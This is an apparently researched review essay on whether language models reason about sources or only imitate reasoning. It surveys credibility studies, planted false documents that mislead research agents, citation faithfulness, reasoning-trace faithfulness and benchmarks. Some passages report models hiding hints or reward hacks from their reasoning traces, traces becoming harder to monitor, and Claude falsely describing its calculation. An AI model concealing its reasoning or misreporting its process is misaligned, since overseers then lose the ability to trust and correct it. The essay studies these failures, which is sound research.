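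Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The newspapers were fictional, so the models can't have remembered them as reliable and must have used the type of source or the circulation figure in the prompt.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference favoured the same source as the preference revealed by the model's behaviour, but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two preferences favoured opposite sources. For example, the largest Gemma model said that older people were more credible, but its answers favoured information from younger ones.

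More troublingly, when the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models preferred the user's version, although saying something twice adds no evidence. Repetition shifted their preferences by about 30 percentage points on average. When two different users each had a copy of the table, the shift was similar, at 34 points. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. They responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. This weakness matters because a network like Pravda can publish the same story on many sites.

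The researchers then told the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. People also often judge less well when they have no time to think. These models had to answer immediately, without writing a reasoning trace, so models that reason first might do better.

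Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to rank real news sources, journals and online shops. Separately, they showed the models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and asked which article was better. Agreement between the models' direct rankings and those implied by their choices varied widely across models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1-Mini, for instance, preferred news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but preferred those with more followers when it chose between articles.

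The researchers also gave the models three articles about each of 3,855 real news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Evidently, a prompt can fail to remove a model's judgement of a source, as well as fail to bring one out.

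Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. When choosing between two versions of a paper on health, models picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time. For papers on computer vision, they picked it only 19% of the time. This resembles trusting an outlet on ice hockey but not on the war. However, a medical journal's name usually appears alongside medical topics in ordinary text, so that association could produce the same result without any reasoning about the source.

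Khan and colleagues also found that a model may fail to recognise a source it would otherwise favour. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. A model could likewise fail to recognise a Pravda site from its web address.

### Research agents and planted documents

Companies now offer research agents, which run many searches and combine the results in a report. These agents have far more chances to check a claim than GPT-4o had in July 2025. In July 2026, two groups tested whether agents use those chances.

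*DRNoise* (2026) contains 100 tasks in which the truth is spread across several records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificates and delivery records show that it was Brindle Components, but no document says so outright. Either of two separate sets of records is enough to work out the answer. The researchers then add a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

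This single document made accuracy collapse.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Of the tasks first solved, share that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

GPT-5.4 found the false document in all 100 tasks, along with at least one true record each time. It made an average of 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. It seems to have stopped searching once it had something that resembled an answer. But that can't fully explain the results, because the researchers describe two cases in which an agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

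A simple model in the paper shows how a capable agent could fail this often. Suppose an agent needs *m* further searches to refute a false claim, and before each one there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the claim. Its probability of ending with the false answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, for example, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The agent would fail that often even if it always interpreted the records correctly once it had them all. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent has already stopped.

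GPT-5.4's results without a search roughly fit this description. When the researchers put all the records directly into the prompt, the model solved all 100 tasks, and when they added the false document, it still solved 91. Since it failed only nine, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which the document had misled it during a search. Firestone recommends this kind of test.

Instructions gave more ambiguous results. Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more detailed instruction raised it to 67, but it gave away the conclusion by telling the model to rely on the records if a summary conflicted with them.

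The source of the false claim had some effect on GPT-5.4's answers. Among tasks it had solved, the model switched to the false answer in 84% when the claim came from a trade magazine, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. But the forum post was also worded more tentatively, which may account for part of the difference. *DRNoise* also differs from the Pravda case because a trade magazine isn't notorious for publishing falsehoods, so trusting one is more a failure to check than a failure to act on a known warning.

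*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on documents that the agents' underlying models had already classed as misleading. The researchers' system, MisKnow-Agent, generated a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and wrote documents to support it. Five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept the 5,933 that all five classed as misleading. They then planted some of these among the search results of agents that ran on three of the same five models.

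No report adopted the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. Reports that only mentioned or refuted the conclusion didn't count. Adding more documents or changing their position in the search results made little difference. Timing mattered far more, as the share of reports that adopted the conclusion rose from 40.5% when the document arrived before the research began to 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that still has searches to make may find something that contradicts the document, whereas one about to write apparently does little checking.

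When the models checked the documents, their only task was to decide whether the documents were misleading. They weren't asked to do this when they wrote a report, so the gap is partly between recognising a problem on request and recognising it unprompted. Context can similarly override facts a model has stored. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8%.

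The supposed source of a planted document influenced the agents, but less than it should have. They adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the document came from a prestigious institution and in 46% when it came from an obscure one. Style had a larger effect. The agents adopted the conclusion in 61% of reports when the document was written like an academic paper and in 37.5% when it was written like a social media post. Google's Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to the institution, adopting the conclusion in 54% of reports for the most prestigious institution and 8% for the least. A researcher who relied on prestige would resist false claims from obscure websites but would be vulnerable to a propagandist who invents an institute.

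Zhu and colleagues also tried two defences on one of the agents. Telling it to verify evidence throughout lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With the weakest of the three models, both defences together worked less well than either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same documents and accepted them too.

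### What each view can claim

The best evidence for the mimicry view is that models are influenced by things that aren't reasons. They changed what they wrote when a source came last in a list, when the same user posted a claim twice, and when a source looked like an academic paper, though none of these makes a claim more likely to be true. o3's near-total acceptance of fan fiction and 4chan posts also looks more like copying than weighing evidence. But some of the same influences affect people, and nobody concludes from the illusory truth effect that people can't reason. Copying also doesn't explain how GPT-5.4 worked out 91 of 100 answers from scattered records when a document it was given stated a different answer.

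Defenders of the unreliable-reasoning view can cite that result and the reasoning models' lower error rates when sources conflict in the SMeL Test. They would expect a model to do better if it can write down a judgement before it answers. However, o3 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in whether they write a trace, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The rating question in *Beyond Belief* is better evidence because the researchers compared each model with itself, although they changed the conversation as well as the judgement.

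Two results also complicate this view. o3, a reasoning model, used more bad material in its summaries than GPT-4o did. A warning improved Gemini-3.6-Flash's ratings, but it made the model's actions more cautious without making them more discerning. If models can reason about sources, using a stronger model or a better prompt doesn't reliably get them to do it.

Kanaan and colleagues call their main result a "belief–action gap". Those who think the dispute is mostly about words can object to this term, since the paper defines credibility as a rating that a model expresses, explicitly not as an inner belief. The models gave notices low ratings and then did what their users told them to do. Ratings and actions can easily differ, because a rating answers a question about the notice, while the action carries out a request. When the user no longer asked for the action, the models acted on far fewer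 of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. They still acted on 27% of them, and describing the result without the word "belief" does not explain why.

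## Whether written reasoning and citations show what produced the answer

A tester could read a chatbot's citations and reasoning trace to find out whether a judgement about a source affected its answer, but only if they accurately record how it reached that answer. The fan-fiction trace gives some reason to doubt this, because the model wrote a warning and then ignored it. Citations are easier to check than traces because researchers can control which documents a model reads.

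### Correct and faithful citations

Suppose a chatbot answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such a citation can be correct without being faithful (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from). The citation is correct if the page supports the statement, but faithful only if the statement also depended on the page. A model that learned about Berlin in training may answer from its parameters and then attach a matching page, which is called post-rationalisation. The link looks the same either way, so a reader who follows it can't tell which happened.

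Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement it is cited for, and the document had a causal effect on that statement. They drew two testable consequences from this definition. If someone changes the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the answer from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should not change, provided the answer stays the same.

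Some systems can't meet this definition because they write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. Others produce the answer and citations together, and those citations may or may not be faithful.

A faithful citation must also be correct, so the share of unfaithful citations is at least as large as the share of incorrect ones. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. They found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page, usually because the page didn't contain the claim. A language model scored the citations, and its scores agreed well with those of human judges on a sample. But it compared each sentence with a copy of the page that the researchers downloaded, which may differ from the text the chatbot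 read, so some of these failures may not be the chatbot's.

The same data show that choosing good sources and reporting them accurately are different skills. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, but 42.3% misrepresented the source. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A list of reputable links is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot reasoned well about its sources, because its answer may have little basis in them.

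### Four planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the second consequence of Wallat and colleagues' definition. They gave a model a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, left the originally cited passage in place, and ran the model again.

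In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary.

To find out how often the planted words caused this, the researchers calculated

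$$\mathrm{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

The first term is how often the model cites the altered passage, and the second is how often it cites the same passage without the planted words. In the main version of the test, the second term is zero because removing the words restores the original input. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage.

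The control matters more in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but that rate alone does not show a severe failure. Without the planted words, the model cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited.

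The main results cover four sets of questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other groups had trained from it.

| Citations that moved to the planted passage | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
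| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training had rewarded the three agents for correct final answers. None had a clearly lower rate than the base model, so the results don't show that learning to answer correctly also taught them to cite faithfully. The only difference too large to put down to chance was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The result makes sense because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. However, the agents normally run their own searches, and here they had to use five passages they hadn't retrieved themselves.

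These models have only about seven billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading chatbots. Wallat and colleagues ran the original planting test on a much larger model, Cohere's Command R+. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage. But they counted only answers that repeated the original statement, and they had no control without planted words, so the difference from Khan and Bhuyan's rates doesn't show that larger models do worse.

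Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how easily matching words planted in a passage attract a citation. It doesn't quite show that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia, as they conclude. After the planting, the cartoon summary does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model that has to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the summary, as the researchers acknowledge. The true share of unfaithful citations could also be higher. A model may have learned in training that Ledger played the Joker, then find a matching passage and cite the right one both times. Its citation would stay the same but would still be a post-rationalisation. A network that publishes enormous amounts of text might attract links through matching words even from answers that reject its claims, and most of the answers with Pravda links in Alyukov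 and colleagues' audit did not support the false claim.

Post-rationalisation also requires the model to have an answer before it consults the page, which is less likely with recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC articles. Models that got 89% to 97% right with web search got 51% to 61% right without it, so many of their correct answers must have depended on pages they found, even if they didn't always cite the right ones.

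GPT-4o linked to a Pravda page in its answer about missiles, and the false claim in that answer probably came from the page. The link may well have faithfully shown where the claim came from, even though GPT-4o should not have relied on the page.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers test reasoning traces in a similar way. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether it appears in the trace. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning contained other justifications and no mention of the pattern.

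Those older models wrote out their steps only when asked. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models have denied seeing a hint while using it.

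Richard Young, at the University of Nevada, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. He first used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, then a second method that searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

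| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
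| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a less strict standard and updates to R1 may all have contributed, so the increase isn't good evidence that traces have become a more reliable record of what produced the answer.

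The two methods differ most on the professor hint. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that the reasoning in almost half of those traces didn't depend on the hint. A trace can mention the professor's opinion but present a scientific argument as decisive. Similarly, a trace about missiles could mention that a page belongs to the Pravda network without treating this as a reason for anything.

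Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. In one condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, and their traces didn't mention the hint, the rate for the remaining switches would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This correction matters less for the other hints, which caused many more switches.

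Models often acknowledge a hint in the trace but not in the final answer. A cruder keyword count found words relating to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young writes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but this overstates the evidence, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer. A chatbot could likewise dismiss a source in its trace without warning the reader in its answer, and most users don't see the trace.

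Hints are artificial, and a critic could object that they trap the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning traces without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river X is longer than river Y and when asked whether Y is longer than X. At least one answer is wrong, and something other than the arguments probably determined both. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but still produced some unfaithful traces.

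### Training that changes only the text

If traces leave things out, a company could try to train the model to write better ones. This can go wrong, as it did at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend. A penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

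During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the traces, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

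The change was smaller than you might expect from the 61%, though. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The traces mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, so most traces at the end still revealed the hack, presumably in fewer words.

A company could get the same result by penalising a model for writing in its reasoning traces that it was using a propaganda site. The model might keep using the site but stop describing it as propaganda. To a tester who read only the traces, it would seem that the model no longer used sites it recognised as propaganda.

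Reading traces is still useful. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that it can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking only at a model's actions and outputs, but warns that this advantage may not last if training changes or models get larger. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, supports this warning, stating that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

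### Answers that come before the end of the trace

Researchers can also test whether a model needs its trace by checking how early its answer is available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe, a small program that they trained to predict the final answer from the activity inside the network.
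- Forced answering, in which they cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

If the probe and forced answering succeed long before the monitor does, the model could have answered earlier than its text suggests.

For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved over the trace, where zero means they improved at the same rate. The difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012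 on the science questions for R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer in R1.

Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. When R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed when the trace reached the difference between the two versions.

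Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative", which suggests a show for an audience. Put more plainly, R1 could have given the same answer earlier. The rest of the trace may still be useful, just as a person who is fairly sure of a sum may check it and sometimes find a mistake.

Boppana and colleagues also examined the "aha moment", which Kambhampati and colleagues dismissed as just another token. They had a language model mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or seemed to realise something. Such steps made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest, so they do seem to reflect some uncertainty inside the model. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot is too strong. The researchers also found no consistent relation between when an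 "aha" occurs and when the prediction shifts.

Other studies from 2026 also found that much of a trace often comes after the answer has stopped changing. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced models to answer every 2,048 tokens. The answer stopped changing before the end in 88% of traces on one set of problems and 83% on another, and within the first 36% of the text in half of all traces. Wrong answers often stopped changing early too, so a long stretch of checking doesn't mean that a model will find its mistake. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after a model first reaches its final answer. This is a looser measure, because the model may abandon that answer and later return to it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found a similar pattern in fairly small models, but its title claims more than this shows, because text that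 doesn't change an answer may be an explanation, a check or just a habit from training.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small Qwen models after each step of a school mathematics solution and asked for the answer. The models could rarely answer correctly early on, and their accuracy rose as the steps accumulated, so they seem to have needed the written steps to do the calculation. But when they were given a finished solution, they tended to copy its stated answer instead of following the steps. This makes an older kind of test harder to interpret, in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. If the text still ends with the original answer, the model may copy it despite the mistakes, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the model never needed the steps.

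Judging a Pravda page is probably more like answering the factual questions than doing the mathematics, because the model has to recall one fact about the network and draw a short conclusion from it. If so, the model could decide whether to use a page before its trace mentions the page. This is a guess, since none of these studies asked models to judge sources.

### What a probe detects

Probes can mislead as well. When a model names several candidate answers in its reasoning trace, it must prepare to write each name just before it appears, and a probe may detect this preparation instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, and looked at the moment just before a model wrote the name of a wrong candidate.

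When Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate, a probe for that candidate was right 96.6% of the time. A probe for the model's eventual answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of about 19%. Just before the model wrote its actual answer, the accuracy of a probe for that answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens earlier to 85.7% one token earlier. Someone who looked only at this rise might conclude that the model had decided, when it was only about to write a word.

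This result is a good reason to distrust a probe on its own, especially near the point where the answer appears in the text, but it doesn't overturn *Reasoning Theater*. Forced answering, which doesn't depend on a probe, also revealed the answers early. When Han and colleagues ran a different test with a Qwen model, on factual questions like those Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was easier to detect than the next name.

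The same paper contains some incidental evidence that models can reason without writing. On a pilot set of logic puzzles about the order of five or seven objects, Qwen3.5-4B solved 58.0% without written steps, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. With written steps, it solved 85.0%. Solving these puzzles requires combining clues, so the model must have done some of that work internally, unless it had found shortcuts in the way the puzzles were written. On a set of artificial puzzles, a Llama model did no better than chance without written steps and got 51.1% right with them. So for some problems, writing out the steps helps produce the answer.

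### Steps that a model did and didn't carry out

A probe can show that a network contains certain information, but not how the network arrived at that information or whether it uses it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic went further and traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, identified the features that became active as Claude answered, and suppressed or changed some of them to see the effect.

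Researchers gave Claude arithmetic problems that required multiplying a number by five. In one, the number was the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote that this was 0.8 and multiplied it by five, and the features inside the network matched the steps in the text. In another, the number was the cosine of 23,423, which Claude couldn't work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a value. The researchers found no sign of a calculation that could have produced that value.

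The third problem used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude again wrote a value for the cosine, but this time the researchers could see where it came from. The network had worked backwards from the user's answer to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by five, then presented that number as if it had calculated the cosine.

All three answers would look similar to a reader, since each gave plausible steps leading to a result. The second and third both gave false accounts of how the network reached its result, but in the third case the network did draw a consequence from something it had read. It inferred that if five times a number is 4, the number must be 0.8. That inference was valid arithmetic but bad reasoning about cosines, and the written steps did not show it.

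The method's readable approximation captures only part of what the network does. The researchers presented a few examples that worked, so the study doesn't show how often each kind of case occurs. They also didn't examine how Claude judged news sources. To apply the method to the Pravda case, researchers would have to find where a model represents that an outlet is unreliable and trace how that affects the answer.

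### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give inaccurate accounts of why they did something. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had played any part.

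In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that in such cases people infer a plausible cause from what they believe usually makes people act that way, rather than observing the cause of their behaviour. Such an explanation is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

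Anthropic's researchers found something very similar in Claude. To add 36 and 59, the network combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned this explanation from human texts, and had no access to the method its network used.

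The comparison with the shoppers works best for explanations and citations that come after the answer, since the shoppers explained their choice of stockings only after making it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer even if it describes the model's internal process poorly. An inaccurate trace can therefore still be useful to a model, as the swapped maze traces may have been during training.

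An unfaithful account is a poor record of what produced the answer, which could have been a bias, a guess or a valid inference that the text left out. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments don't show that there was good reasoning behind the mistaken reports, since being on the right is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings. But a mathematician who misremembers how she found a proof has still found one. Similarly, Claude made up its cosine without calculating it, but still worked out 0.8 from the user's hint.

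## Tests that could tell reasoning from imitation

Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude's neural network and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. Most testers can't do that, but they can change one thing a model reads and check whether its answer changes in the right way. The test is informative only if a model that reasons about its sources would respond to the change differently from one that imitates reasoning. Asking about the Pravda network isn't enough, because a model may have learned from its training both the usual description of the network and a habit of avoiding its name.

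A test must also give the model a fair chance of answering correctly and let the tester tell why the model got an answer wrong. Some well-known tests of reasoning have not met these requirements.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of tasks that models already did well, to make what they called counterfactual tasks. They asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. They also had the models run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. Someone who understands addition can carry at nine as well as at ten, unlike someone who has only memorised sums.

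A model could also fail because it ignored the new rule. To check this, the researchers asked a simpler question for each task, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones.

Across the 11 tasks, the models mostly did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. Familiarity seemed to matter a lot. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though those are closer to base 10. But models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were generally better at the changed version too. Wu and colleagues therefore placed reasoning and reciting on a continuum, rejecting the either-or choice in their title.

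Changing a rule can also make a task harder. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises later benchmarks for changing the documents or questions along with the facts, because a lower score could then have several causes. It keeps the task the same and replaces only familiar names with invented ones.

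Newer models still have trouble with changed rules. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, can work out scientific laws from observations. With a fixed set of observations, they recovered 58.6% of historical laws on average, but none of the altered versions. For laws from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, they recovered an average of 21.3% of the real laws and 8.9% of the altered ones. This suggests that knowing a famous law may keep a model from accepting a different one. But the models may also have had too little data, since four observations were enough to fit many of the real laws but not to determine the altered ones. A physicist would also need more data to find an unknown law than to confirm a familiar one. In an adaptive version of the task, GPT-6 Astra's success on altered recent laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's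 fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on the long-run consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models, but both were far from perfect. Such questions require a lot of knowledge as well as inference. A test about sources can be much simpler, as long as changing the premise doesn't also make the task harder.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

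*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can get bigger while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

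Models such as o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but failed almost every time on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

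In the same month, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles, which they describe only as "less suitable", and Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

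Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions run into a model's output limit, or that models stop early as if the limit were lower than it is. One model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". This objection is weaker, because at ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models were already failing at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early leaves the list of moves unfinished, but it doesn't explain a wrong move near the beginning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a rerun of Hanoi in which no answer reached the output limit.

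A better explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, its probability of solving the whole puzzle is

$$P=p^{\,2^N-1}$$

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p* = 0.99, independently of the others, its chance of solving Hanoi without a mistake is 73% for five disks but only 8% for eight. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit rule for every move, but their accuracy still collapsed in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many model calls that solved Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Models can evidently make the individual moves, though in this case a system designed around them kept the whole sequence correct.

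Accumulated errors don't explain the failure on River Crossing, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. A model that made 99% of its moves correctly would solve it about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than a few people, which would fit the mimicry view. Lawsen replies that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a Hanoi move requires almost no choice.

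Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were only a few trials. So having to write out thousands of moves was part of why models failed at the puzzle. But a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning, since it is a standard textbook example that a model could have memorised.

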